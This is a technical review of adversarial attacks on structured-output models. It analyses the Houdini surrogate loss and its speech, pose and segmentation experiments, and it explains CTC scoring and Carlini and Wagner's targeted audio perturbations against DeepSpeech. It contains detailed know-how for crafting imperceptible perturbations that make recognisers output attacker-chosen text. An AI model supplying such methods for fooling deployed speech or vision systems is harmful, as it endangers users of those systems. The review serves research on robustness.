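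For classifiers, researchers have proved precise versions of the looser kind. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, summarise the results for two classes in terms of excess, the amount by which a loss exceeds the best achievable. The excess error is at most proportional to the excess hinge loss, and at most proportional to the square root of the excess logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). Tightening the second bound tenfold therefore requires reducing the excess logistic loss a hundredfold. The hinge loss loses its guarantee with more than two classes, and Keshet notes that the structured hinge loss is also inconsistent.

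The log loss has a different weakness. Suppose a recording is ambiguous, and the correct transcript is A with probability 0.4 and B or C with probability 0.3 each. B and C are nearly identical, with a task loss of 0.1 between them, while A differs completely from both, with a task loss of 1. A model that perfectly minimises the log loss learns these probabilities, and the decoder outputs A, with an expected task loss of 0.6. The expected task loss of B is only 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43. A decoder that minimised expected task loss would choose B, so the inconsistency comes from combining the log loss with a decoder that picks the highest-scoring transcript.

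McAllester and Keshet proved that the probit and ramp losses are consistent in the strong sense for a predictor that draws fresh noise for its weights each time it runs. For models that also infer hidden structure, such as the alignment between a recording and its transcript, they know of a case in which the probit loss approaches the optimum but the predictor without noise does not. They also argue that no convex surrogate can be consistent in this sense, because outliers can pull the learned weights away from the optimum without affecting the optimal task loss.

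Convex losses can still satisfy looser definitions. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) develops a family of such losses for tasks with exponentially many outputs. Mohri and Zhong prove that, for their own losses, the excess task loss is at most the excess surrogate loss. They assume a family of scoring functions that can produce any scores at a given input, and they correct for the trade-offs between inputs that cause the problem with outliers.

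### Upper and lower bounds

A learner chooses weights to make an average small, whereas an attacker takes the weights as given and changes one input to make the loss large. Both differences count against the argument for consistent surrogates, but the averaging matters less. Mohri and Zhong's proof works input by input. If an input has only one correct output, their result reduces to

$$\ell(\hat y, y) \;\le\; L(x, y) - \min L$$

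where the minimum is over all possible scores. This holds for a single input, with no average, but it still doesn't help an attacker. A small surrogate loss rules out a large error, while a large surrogate loss is compatible with no error at all.

The probit loss fails in the same way despite its stronger guarantee. Suppose 1,000 candidates have almost equal scores, with the correct one slightly ahead and the others each having a task loss of 1. If the noise moves each score independently, each candidate has the highest score in about one draw in a thousand. The probit loss is then about 0.999, almost its maximum, but the real decoder still outputs the correct answer. Similarly, in the transcript example, the ramp loss would be 0.99 if "a hat" trailed "the cat" by 0.01, even though the decoder would make no error.

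*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* concludes that, for classifiers, a defender should minimise an upper bound on the error and an attacker should maximise a lower bound. The paper also claims that cross-entropy can grow arbitrarily large without the classifier making an error. This is possible only if the number of classes $K$ also grows, because a cross-entropy above $\ln K$ guarantees a wrong label.

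Structured prediction makes $K$ enormous. An alphabet of 28 symbols gives $28^{20}$ strings of 20 characters, so the threshold is $20 \ln 28$, or about 67. Suppose the model predicts each character independently. If every correct character has a probability just above 1/28 and the other symbols share the rest evenly, the loss is just below the threshold and the whole string is correct. If 19 correct characters are certain and the last has a probability of $e^{-67}$, the loss is just above the threshold and one letter is wrong. But if a single wrong symbol narrowly beats the correct one at every position, all 20 letters are wrong and the loss is only $20 \ln 2$, or about 14. A loss above the threshold still guarantees an error, but possibly in only one letter, and much more damaging outputs can have a far lower loss.

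The same problem appears with three transcripts. The table compares the original scores with those after two possible perturbations, P and Q:

| | Original | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "the cat" (correct) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score of "the cap" | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Score of "a hat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Task loss of the decoder's choice | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hinge loss | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
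| Log loss | 0.71 | 4.02 | 1.07 |
| Ramp loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lower-bound ramp loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An attacker guided by the hinge or log loss would choose P, although Q gets twice as many words wrong, because both losses keep growing as "the cap" extends its lead, long after the decoder has switched to it. The ramp loss ranks P and Q correctly here. But if "the cat" had started with a score of 5.0, the ramp and hinge losses would both be zero with zero gradient, so the attacker couldn't use either to decide how to change an input that the model handles confidently.

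The last row shows a variant that McAllester and Keshet propose for training:

$$L'_{\text{ramp}}(x, y) = \max_{y'} g(x, y') - \max_{y'}\big[g(x, y') - \ell(y', y)\big]$$

The second maximum is at least $g(x, \hat y) - \ell(\hat y, y)$, so the whole expression is at most $\ell(\hat y, y)$. This makes it a lower bound on the task loss, so a value of 0.5 means the task loss is at least 0.5. McAllester and Keshet call it frustrating that this loss is zero when all the weights are zero, since a learner could then minimise it without learning anything. An attacker can't exploit the weights in this way, but the loss and its gradient are both zero whenever the correct output scores highest, so the loss can't guide the attack to a first error. It also ranks P above Q, because a lower bound can understate the damage.

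Any lower bound on the error must be zero or negative wherever the output is correct. To be useful there, it must be negative and rise as the input nears the decision boundary, as the margin loss for classifiers does. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* proves that maximising the margin for each wrong class in turn is equivalent to maximising the classification error. If the largest margin found is positive, the attacker has an adversarial example. If the true maximum is zero or less, no perturbation within the budget changes the label, although a gradient search may miss that maximum.

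Nobody can run a separate search for each of $28^{20}$ strings, but the attacker can group the outputs by their task loss. For a chosen level of damage $c$, define

$$M_c(x) = \max_{y' :\, \ell(y', y) \ge c} g(x, y') \;-\; \max_{y' :\, \ell(y', y) < c} g(x, y')$$

If $M_c$ is positive, the highest-scoring output has a task loss of at least $c$. In the example with $c = 1$, $M_c$ is −1.5 for the original scores, −5.5 for P and 0.1 for Q, so this margin identifies the right perturbation and has a gradient at the start. Computing it takes two decoder runs, each restricted to some of the outputs, and the restriction is hard to impose when the task loss does not split into parts. An attacker could instead take both maxima over a short list from beam search, but a positive $M_c$ would then no longer guarantee a task loss of at least $c$.

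Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to offer a guarantee for attack losses on structured outputs. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) studies error under attack, but it analyses the learner's loss, not the attacker's. It proves, under mild assumptions, that the convex losses commonly used to train robust two-class models have no useful bound of Mohri and Zhong's kind. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves bounds for convex losses, but they depend on the data distribution and also concern the training of two-class models. For structured outputs, *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) shows that a convex surrogate for many linked yes-or-no labels is inconsistent for its intended task, but consistent if the predictor may abstain on some labels.

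### When an ordinary training loss is enough

The argument against upper bounds applies only to untargeted attacks. A targeted attacker wants the decoder to output a particular $t$ and therefore minimises a loss, as a learner does. If the log loss for $t$ falls below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, then $t$ has more than half of the total probability and no other output can be more probable. Reducing the structured hinge loss for $t$ to zero also forces the task loss between the output and $t$ to zero. Both guarantees assume that the decoder finds the highest-scoring output, which beam search may not do. The budget may also run out before the loss gets that low.

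An attacker who would accept any error can still optimise for a specific one. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) aims to protect private speech by making recognisers transcribe it wrongly. It computes perturbations towards a fixed target text, using an ordinary CTC or cross-entropy loss.

A surrogate without any guarantee may also work well for an untargeted attack. Cisse and colleagues say that, at best, one can expect a high positive correlation between a training loss and the task loss. The attacker needs that correlation only for the inputs that the search visits within the budget. The examples with 20 characters use scores that are possible in principle, but a real network may not produce such scores for any nearby input. Training offers some indirect support, since Berman and colleagues raised intersection over union with a loss from the same family as the Lovász hinge, the inconsistent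 surrogate for linked yes-or-no labels.

An attacker, unlike a learner, can also check the result directly. A learner needs a theoretical guarantee about the surrogate because the model will be used on inputs that aren't available during training. The attacker can run the real decoder on every perturbed input, measure the task loss and keep the input with the highest loss, so a successful attack doesn't need that guarantee. If the attack fails, however, the attacker cannot tell from the failure alone whether the model is robust or the surrogate misdirected the search.

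## Houdini, a loss built around the task score

Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini, a surrogate loss for attacks. It multiplies the task loss, treated as a plain number, by a factor that depends on the network's scores. The gradient comes from that factor.

### The loss and its gradient

Let $m = g(x, y) - g(x, \hat y)$ be the margin by which the correct output $y$ leads the decoder's choice $\hat y$. Cisse and colleagues compare this margin with a random number $\gamma$ from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

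$$L_H(x, y) = P(\gamma > m) \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

The probability is the area under the bell curve to the right of $m$:

$$P(\gamma > m) = \int_m^\infty \varphi(v)\, dv, \qquad \varphi(v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-v^2/2}$$

As $m$ grows, this area shrinks at the rate $\varphi(m)$. The margin rises one for one with the score of $y$, falls one for one with the score of $\hat y$ and doesn't depend on any other candidate. The task loss is constant as long as the decoder's choice stays the same. The chain rule therefore gives

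$$\nabla_x L_H = \varphi(m)\; \ell(\hat y, y)\; \big[\nabla_x g(x, \hat y) - \nabla_x g(x, y)\big]$$

An attacker who follows this gradient raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the correct one. Each step takes one decoder run to find $\hat y$ and one backward pass through the network.

The probit loss adds noise to all the weights, whereas Houdini adds it to a single number, the margin, so the average has a closed-form formula and can be computed without running the decoder repeatedly. At a margin of 1.0 the probability is 0.16, the same as in the earlier two-candidate example for the probit loss. With more than two candidates the losses differ, because Houdini uses only two of the outputs.

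The Gaussian factor $\varphi(m)$ is 0.40 at a tie, 0.24 at a margin of 1 and about 0.0000015 at a margin of 5. If the task loss is 0.5, the gradient with respect to the two scores is therefore ±0.12 at a margin of 1 and ±0.0000007 at a margin of 5. Cisse and colleagues expect the margin to be small for a trained network, which would keep the exponential close to 1. That is plausible for the runner-up when the prediction is uncertain, but a confident network can give even its second choice a much lower score.

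When the decoder's output is wrong, its score is at least that of the correct output, so $m$ is zero or negative and the probability lies between one half and 1. Houdini then satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(\hat y, y) \;\le\; L_H(x, y) \;\le\; \ell(\hat y, y)$$

Cisse and colleagues point out that Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss and converges to it as the wrong output's lead grows. The same formula also shows that Houdini is at least half the task loss, so an output with at least twice the task loss of another always gets the higher value. In the earlier example with three transcripts, perturbation P put "the cap" ahead of "the cat" by 4.0, and Q put the worse transcript "a hat" ahead by only 0.1. Houdini is 0.50 for P and 0.54 for Q, so it ranks them correctly, unlike the hinge and log losses.

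These bounds are weaker than the consistency result McAllester and Keshet proved for the probit loss. Cisse and colleagues call Houdini a consistent approximation of the task loss, but they support this with the bound and the limit rather than a theorem about minimising Houdini on data.

### An untargeted attack starts from a correct output

The attacker usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly. Then $\hat y = y$, so the task loss is zero, and Houdini and its gradient are zero too. The attacker therefore cannot use the formula as written to cause the first error.

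Cisse and colleagues get around this by putting another output in the place of $\hat y$, and they suggest the second-highest scorer as one possibility. Call the substitute $a$. With the original scores of 2.0 for "the cat", 1.8 for "the cap" and 0.5 for "a hat", the two possible substitutes give:

| Substitute $a$ | Margin $m$ | $P(\gamma > m)$ | Task loss of $a$ | Loss | Size of gradient at the scores |
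|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the cap" | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| "a hat" | 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Both rows now have a usable gradient, but the surrogate is no longer a lower bound on the task loss. The decoder still outputs "the cat", so the task loss is zero, while the surrogate is 0.21 or 0.07. A positive surrogate value therefore doesn't prove that the model has made an error.

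Wiyatno and colleagues say that the gradient still points smoothly towards a change in the score gap when a perturbation doesn't alter the metric. This is true only when the loss uses a substitute for the decoder's own choice. With the decoder's own choice, the loss stays at zero until the first error and then jumps to at least half the task loss, so the attack has no gradient to follow towards that error.

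After the first error, the original formula works, but it mainly increases the lead of the current wrong output. Under perturbation P, "the cap" leads by 4.0, so the Gaussian factor is about 0.0001, and the loss has no gradient with respect to the score of "a hat". An attacker who wants both words wrong has to choose "a hat" as the substitute.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired output $t$ and lowers the loss. The decoder's choice differs from $t$ at the start, so the task loss between them is positive and the formula needs no substitute. Since the task loss is at most twice Houdini, driving Houdini to zero forces the decoder to output the target.

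### When the task loss affects the direction of a step

For a single pair of outputs, the task loss and the Gaussian factor are positive numbers that multiply the whole gradient. A sign step discards the gradient's length, and so does a step that rescales the gradient to a fixed $L_2$ length. Both leave only the direction of

$$\nabla_x g(x, a) - \nabla_x g(x, y)$$

which is the gradient of an ordinary margin loss. An attacker who replaced the word error rate in the formula with the constant 1 would compute exactly the same perturbation. This is a consequence of the formula, not something that Cisse and colleagues claim, and it applies to their own speech and pose attacks, which use sign steps and normalised steps. The task loss can still influence such an attack through the choice of $a$.

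The weights do matter when the attacker adds up terms for many joints or pixels. In the earlier example of two output pixels with conflicting gradients of 0.8 and −0.7, equal weights give a sum of 0.1, so a sign step brightens the input pixel. If an error at the second output pixel counts twice as much, the sum is 0.8 − 1.4 = −0.6, and the sign step darkens the input pixel instead.

The Gaussian factor can have an even larger effect. The table compares it with the corresponding weight from cross-entropy for a part with two possible labels:

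| Lead of the correct label | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian factor in Houdini | 0.0000015 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.0000015 |
| Weight in cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to parts that are already badly wrong, where further changes achieve nothing. Houdini uses a limited budget better by concentrating on parts near a decision boundary, but it almost ignores parts that are confidently right. A joint with a lead of 5 has about 1/160,000 of the weight of a joint with a lead of 1, so the attack barely targets it until other changes happen to reduce its lead.

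The effect of the loss therefore depends on how the scores combine. Wiyatno and colleagues interpret the score of a whole pose as the product of its keypoints' confidences, and the score of a label map as the product of the class probabilities at its pixels. Under this interpretation, each image has a single pair of outputs, and normalising the gradient removes both factors. But Cisse and colleagues' formula for choosing a wrong position in the pose attack refers to one place on a heatmap, which fits better with a separate term for each joint.

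Even when each joint or pixel has its own term, the task loss may be the same in every term. If a joint's substitute position is always outside the PCKh threshold, every joint has the same task loss, so the terms differ only in their Gaussian factor. mIoU can't be divided into per-pixel losses, and multiplying every pixel's term by the mIoU loss of the whole image again changes the size of the gradient but not its direction.

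### Speech: a large gain over CTC

Cisse and colleagues attacked a speech recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, trained with the CTC loss on spectrograms (which show the strength of each frequency over time). Before the attack, it had a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5% on Librispeech, a collection of read audiobooks. For each of the 2,620 recordings in the clean test set, they made one adversarial version with Houdini and one with CTC, under four $L_\infty$ budgets. The substitute output was always "Forty Two".

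| Budget $\epsilon$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER with CTC | 20% | 29.8% | 51% | 68% |
| WER with Houdini | 46.5% | 66.5% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| Character error rate with CTC | 2.5% | 4% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Character error rate with Houdini | 4.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 12% |

At the smallest budget, the Houdini attack produces a WER 2.3 times that of the CTC attack. The CTC attack needs a budget almost four times as large to reach a similar WER. This shows that increasing the training loss is not always a good way to increase WER.

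It does not show that putting WER into the loss caused the improvement. If a reference transcript has two or more words and contains neither "forty" nor "two", changing it into "forty two" takes as many word edits as the transcript has words, so the task loss in the formula is 1. For most recordings, WER therefore multiplies the gradient by 1, and the sign step would discard any other value.

If the scores are log-probabilities, the two attacks take the steps

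$$\text{CTC: } \mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \ln P(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \text{Houdini: } \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln P(a \mid x) - \nabla_x \ln P(y \mid x)\big)$$

The only difference is the push towards "forty two". The experiment suggests that pushing towards a specific wrong transcript works better than only pushing away from the right one, even though the attacker doesn't need the model to output it. An attack that minimises the CTC loss for "forty two", or a plain margin between the two transcripts, would be a useful control, but Cisse and colleagues report neither.

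The Houdini paper defines the score of a transcript as the sum over all paths that produce it, but does not say whether to take the logarithm. With plain probabilities, "forty two" would start with a probability of almost zero, so its gradient would also be almost zero. The Houdini step would then coincide with the CTC step, which is hard to reconcile with the measured gap between the two. With logarithms, the margin can easily exceed 15, and the Gaussian factor then rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An implementation that uses logarithms therefore has to leave out the factor or rescale the scores.

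The two error rates in the table are also hard to reconcile. An English word and the space after it take up about five or six characters, so a character error rate of 4.5% means roughly one wrong character for every four words. Since a wrong letter can spoil only one word, wrong letters could account for errors in about a quarter of the words at most, yet 46.5% are wrong. Missing or extra spaces can each cause two word errors, but the errors in the published example are mostly wrong letters, where the recogniser turned "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". The comparison between the two losses may still be sound, since the same measures apply to both, but the absolute figures deserve some caution.

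#### Could listeners hear the difference?

To test whether people notice the perturbation, Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test with 100 adversarial recordings and about 100 listeners. Each listener heard the original and the adversarial version in random order, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. At least nine people judged each recording. Overall, listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

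Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference is not statistically significant. But with at least 900 independent answers, guessing would produce a result this far from 50% only about once in forty tests. Answers from the same listener are probably correlated, which makes that calculation less reliable. In any case, the effect is small, equivalent to listeners hearing the difference in about 7% of cases and guessing in the rest.

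The listening test probably covers only the smallest budget, because Cisse and colleagues give the same 53.73% in a comparison with the probit loss at $\epsilon = 0.05$. They report no listening result for $\epsilon = 0.3$, where WER reached 96.1%, so their results don't show that Houdini can make nearly every word wrong without listeners hearing the change.

For the probit comparison, Cisse and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the network, which took 20 times as much computation. The probit attack did more damage, with a character error rate of 5.97% against 4.50% for Houdini, but listeners could tell every one of its recordings from the original. Cisse and colleagues attribute the audible difference to the noise in the weights, which seems to add white noise to the sound. They had earlier said that a stable probit gradient takes hundreds to thousands of decoder runs,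 so 20 copies may have been too few for a fair test of that loss.

#### Chosen transcripts and an unknown recogniser

The targeted speech attack was much less successful. Cisse and colleagues pushed the recogniser towards a chosen transcript over several iterations. When the target sounded similar to the original, the output moved closer to the target without matching it. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but often unlike the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks are much harder on speech than on images. Carlini and Wagner overturned that conclusion within months by using a different loss.

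They also tested transfer by playing recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose weights they did not have. Google Voice transcribed the originals almost correctly and the adversarial versions badly. For example, it transcribed the adversarial version of "her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". The paper gives only a few examples and no success rate, so the test shows that transfer can occur but not how often.

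### Pose: fewer than one joint in a hundred still correct

For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues attacked a stacked hourglass network, a heatmap model that repeatedly shrinks and enlarges its internal maps. They used 3,000 validation images from MPII, a benchmark of people in everyday activities. At each step they moved the image 0.1 along the normalised gradient, until the attack converged.

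For each joint at position $p$, they chose the substitute by

$$a = \arg\max_{\tilde y :\, \|\tilde p - p\| > \alpha h} g(x, \tilde y)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the position of the candidate $\tilde y$, $h$ is the head size and $\alpha$ is 0.5. This is the highest-scoring position that PCKh would count as wrong. The metric therefore does shape the direction of the attack, but through this restricted search and not through the multiplication by the task loss. It resembles the margin $M_c$ from the previous section, which compares the best sufficiently harmful output with the best harmless one.

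After 100 steps, PCKh had fallen from 89.4 to 0.57 with Houdini, but only to 24.12 with the usual training loss, the squared error over the heatmap. In their July 2017 preprint, Cisse and colleagues add that the squared error didn't reach a comparable result even after 300 steps. They also note that the wrong poses look plausible, with the network confusing left and right limbs, misplacing joints slightly or combining joints from several people. One would expect such mistakes if the attack raises the score of the most credible position outside the threshold, and each counts as a full error under PCKh.

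This result is more direct evidence for a task-adapted loss than the speech result is. However, Shah and colleagues later used the network's own training loss, with 100 sign-gradient steps, to reduce PCKh to less than 5% of its original value on every model they tested. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. If Cisse and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, their perturbations had a root-mean-square size of only about 1.2 levels for Houdini and 2.4 for squared error. Houdini's main advantage may therefore be that it needs a smaller change.

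### Segmentation: a smaller perturbation for the same damage

The segmentation experiment used Dilation10, a network that covers a wider area of the image by spacing out its filters, on the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The baseline was the negative log-likelihood at each pixel, the usual training loss. Here Cisse and colleagues recorded the size of the perturbation when the attack had halved mIoU, and again when it converged or reached 300 steps, rather than comparing mIoU at a fixed budget.

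They called this size perceptibility and computed it as

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

for an image with $n$ pixels, so it is a root mean square and not a judgement by viewers. The preprint reports the same measure for pose. The table combines the two tasks, with the halfway point for pose set at 50% correct keypoints:

| Attack | Halfway, training loss | Halfway, Houdini | At the end, training loss | At the end, Houdini |
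|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

In the untargeted segmentation attack, Houdini halved mIoU with a perturbation 30% smaller than the baseline loss needed, and its final perturbation was 19% smaller. In the targeted segmentation attack, Houdini's perturbation was 27% smaller at the halfway point but slightly larger at convergence. For pose, its final perturbation was 48% smaller in the untargeted attack. In the targeted pose attack, it was only 2% smaller at the halfway point and 11% smaller at the end.

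The advantage is thus smallest in targeted attacks, even though the formula needs no substitute there. This is probably because the training loss is already a good surrogate, so Houdini has less to correct.

The comparison at the end of the segmentation attack is also weak because the paper gives the size of the final perturbation without the mIoU that each loss reached. Only the halfway columns compare the losses at equal damage. The differences are tiny in absolute terms, and a viewer would be unlikely to notice either of the untargeted perturbations that halve mIoU. Their root-mean-square size is 0.9 brightness steps for the training loss and 0.7 for Houdini, where one step is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record at a single pixel.

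The same pattern holds for the structural similarity index, which measures how similar two images look and is 1 for identical images. When the untargeted attacks had halved mIoU, the index was 0.9989 with the training loss and 0.9995 with Houdini.

Cisse and colleagues also made the network output the segmentation of a different street, and in one case the outline of a minion (a cartoon character), while the image looked unchanged. These examples show how vulnerable the network was, but they don't by themselves show that Houdini is the better loss, because both losses could drive targeted attacks.

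### What the reviewers questioned

In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, both reviewers rated it only marginally above the acceptance threshold. One considered the speech result clearly better than the baseline but found no large difference on the image tasks. The other concluded from the pose and segmentation tables that the losses performed similarly, and asked whether the main advantage over probit was computing time.

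The objection fits the targeted rows best and is less convincing for untargeted pose, where Houdini halved the final perturbation. The final paper replaces the preprint's pose table with the drop to 0.57 against 24.12, which makes the difference much easier to see. It also adds the comparison with probit, so the revision seems to respond to both points.

One reviewer also heard a buzzing in the attached audio files and suspected that it came from the method used to convert spectrograms back into sound. If the conversion affected the original and adversarial recordings equally, it could have made the listening test harder by masking the perturbation. The paper doesn't describe how the original versions in that test were produced. The same reviewer found the notation confusing, partly because $y$ stands for both the correct output and any possible output. The final text keeps some of this ambiguity,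 which makes the terms for joints and pixels hard to reconstruct.

### What later researchers kept

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) wrote their own implementation of Houdini for *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* and used it for targeted attacks on two segmentation networks. Their targets included a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour and a street without cars. They found that the examples barely transferred, even between networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The few recordings that fooled Google Voice are therefore weak evidence about transfer in segmentation.

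Xiao and colleagues also found a way to detect the attack. They cut two overlapping patches from an image, segmented each separately and compared the labels where the patches overlapped. The labels agreed well for ordinary images and poorly for adversarial ones. In their tests, the comparison separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, both for Houdini and for an earlier segmentation attack. Neither attack is designed to keep a pixel's label stable when its surroundings change.

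Attackers seeking better results usually dropped Houdini's product of probability and task loss. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with CTC loss and a margin at each audio frame. Shah and colleagues, who named Houdini as the closest earlier work, used the pose networks' ordinary losses. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) still targets mIoU, but it optimises an upper bound that splits over pixels because mIoU over a whole test set is intractable to optimise directly. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) looks for the smallest perturbation that works and contrasts this with Houdini's maximisation within a fixed budget.

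Houdini is now mainly of historical interest in research on segmentation attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) includes it among the early methods it surveys. *FSPGD* (2025) compares its attack with several newer ones and with the other early segmentation attack that Xiao and colleagues used, but not with Houdini. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses PGD and three segmentation variants of it as baselines.

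The pose result has outlasted the method. *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, cites the fall in score from 89.4 to 0.57 as evidence that the hourglass network is vulnerable. The fall does show that, but the argument for a special loss depends on the comparison with squared error, which left the score at 24.12 after the same number of steps.

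## Speech recognition, where the alignment is unknown

Training data for speech recognition usually pair a recording with its transcript but don't mark when the speaker says each letter. A network that outputs one symbol per frame therefore needs a loss that works without this information. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss DeepSpeech uses, adds up the probabilities of every possible timing of the transcript.

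### How CTC scores a transcript

An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, either a character or the blank, and the collapsing rule (merge repeats, then delete blanks) turns it into text. A double letter therefore needs a blank between the two letters, because "l, l" becomes "l", while "l, blank, l" becomes "ll".

If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $t$, and $\mathcal{A}(y)$ is the set of alignments that collapse to the transcript $y$, then

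$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{A}(y)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln P(y \mid x)$$

Take three frames and an alphabet with the single letter a. Suppose that in every frame the blank (written as a dash) has probability 0.6 and "a" has probability 0.4. There are eight alignments and three possible transcripts:

| Transcript | Alignments | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
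| (empty) | – – – | 0.216 |
| a | a – –, – a –, – – a, a a –, – a a, a a a | 0.688 |
| aa | a – a | 0.096 |

The most probable alignment is three blanks, since no other alignment has a probability above 0.144. But the most probable transcript is "a", because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of six alignments.

Listing alignments soon becomes impossible. A text of $U$ characters without double letters has $\binom{T+U}{2U}$ alignments with $T$ frames, which is about $10^{32}$ for 20 characters in two seconds of audio. Dynamic programming avoids the list by grouping alignments that have reached the same point in the text. It first writes the text with a blank before, between and after the characters, which for "a" gives the sequence $z$ = (blank, a, blank). Let $\alpha_t(s)$ be the total probability of all partial alignments that are at position $s$ of this sequence after $t$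 frames. From one frame to the next, an alignment can stay where it is, advance one position, or skip the blank between two different characters:

$$\alpha_t(s) = p_t(z_s)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-2)\big]$$

The last term counts only if $z_s$ is a character and differs from $z_{s-2}$. For the transcript "a" the values are:

| Position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
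|---|---|---|---|
| Blank before a | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.216 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.304 |
| Blank after a | 0 | 0.24 | 0.384 |

For example, the 0.40 in the middle is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6). An alignment may end on the last character or on the blank after it, so the transcript's probability is 0.304 + 0.384 = 0.688, as before. For 20 characters and 100 frames, the table has only 4,100 cells. Each cell is a sum of products, so backpropagation can carry the gradient through the table to the probabilities in every frame.

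### Greedy and beam-search decoding

In the example, a greedy decoder finds the most probable alignment, three blanks, and outputs nothing. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that produce the same text. After one frame, the empty text has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. After two frames they have 0.36 and 0.64, and after three they have 0.216 and 0.688. A beam that keeps two texts therefore outputs "a". A beam that keeps only one discards "a" after the first frame and again after the second, so it outputs nothing.

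The attacker's target here is "a", and the CTC loss is already 0.37. That is below $\ln 2$, so the target is more probable than any other transcript, yet the greedy decoder still doesn't output it. Guaranteeing that it will requires a much lower loss. If the target has $N$ alignments and total probability $P$, and the decoder picks an alignment of some other text, that alignment has probability at most $1 - P$. Each of the target's alignments is at most as probable as the one picked, so $P \le N(1 - P)$. Only a loss below $\ln(1 + 1/N)$ rules this out. The threshold is 0.15 for the six alignments of "a" and practically zero for $10^{32}$ alignments. This is the worst case, and a trained network usually concentrates the probability on far fewer alignments.

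### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation that makes the decoder output a chosen phrase $t$ exactly. Gradient descent can't handle this condition directly, so they replaced it with a penalty $c \cdot \ell(x + \delta, t)$. Ideally, $\ell$ is zero or negative exactly when the decoder outputs $t$. For an image classifier, the best other class's score minus the target class's score has this property. The equivalent for speech would compare the target with the best of all other transcripts, which requires searching exponentially many texts. The formula would also depend on the decoder, since greedy and beam search can give different answers for the same probabilities.

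Carlini and Wagner therefore began with the CTC loss. When this loss is zero, the target text has probability 1, so the decoder must output it. But the decoder can also output the target while the loss is well above zero. In one example they plot, this happened once the loss fell below 10, when the target's probability was only about 0.00005. The remaining probability was presumably spread over so many other texts that the decoder chose none of them. Because further changes to the audio can still lower the loss after the attack has succeeded, the final perturbation may be louder than necessary.

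They measured loudness by comparing peaks:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Minimising the peak directly made the search oscillate, so they solved

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(x + \delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

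They started with a high limit $\tau$ and lowered it each time they found a solution, until they found no more. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each variable, for up to 5,000 steps.

The gradient can pass through the mel-frequency preprocessing because every step is differentiable (a linear Fourier transform, the energy in each frequency band, logarithms and another linear transform). Earlier researchers had built hidden voice commands one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole recording at once, which suits a network whose recurrent layers carry information between frames.

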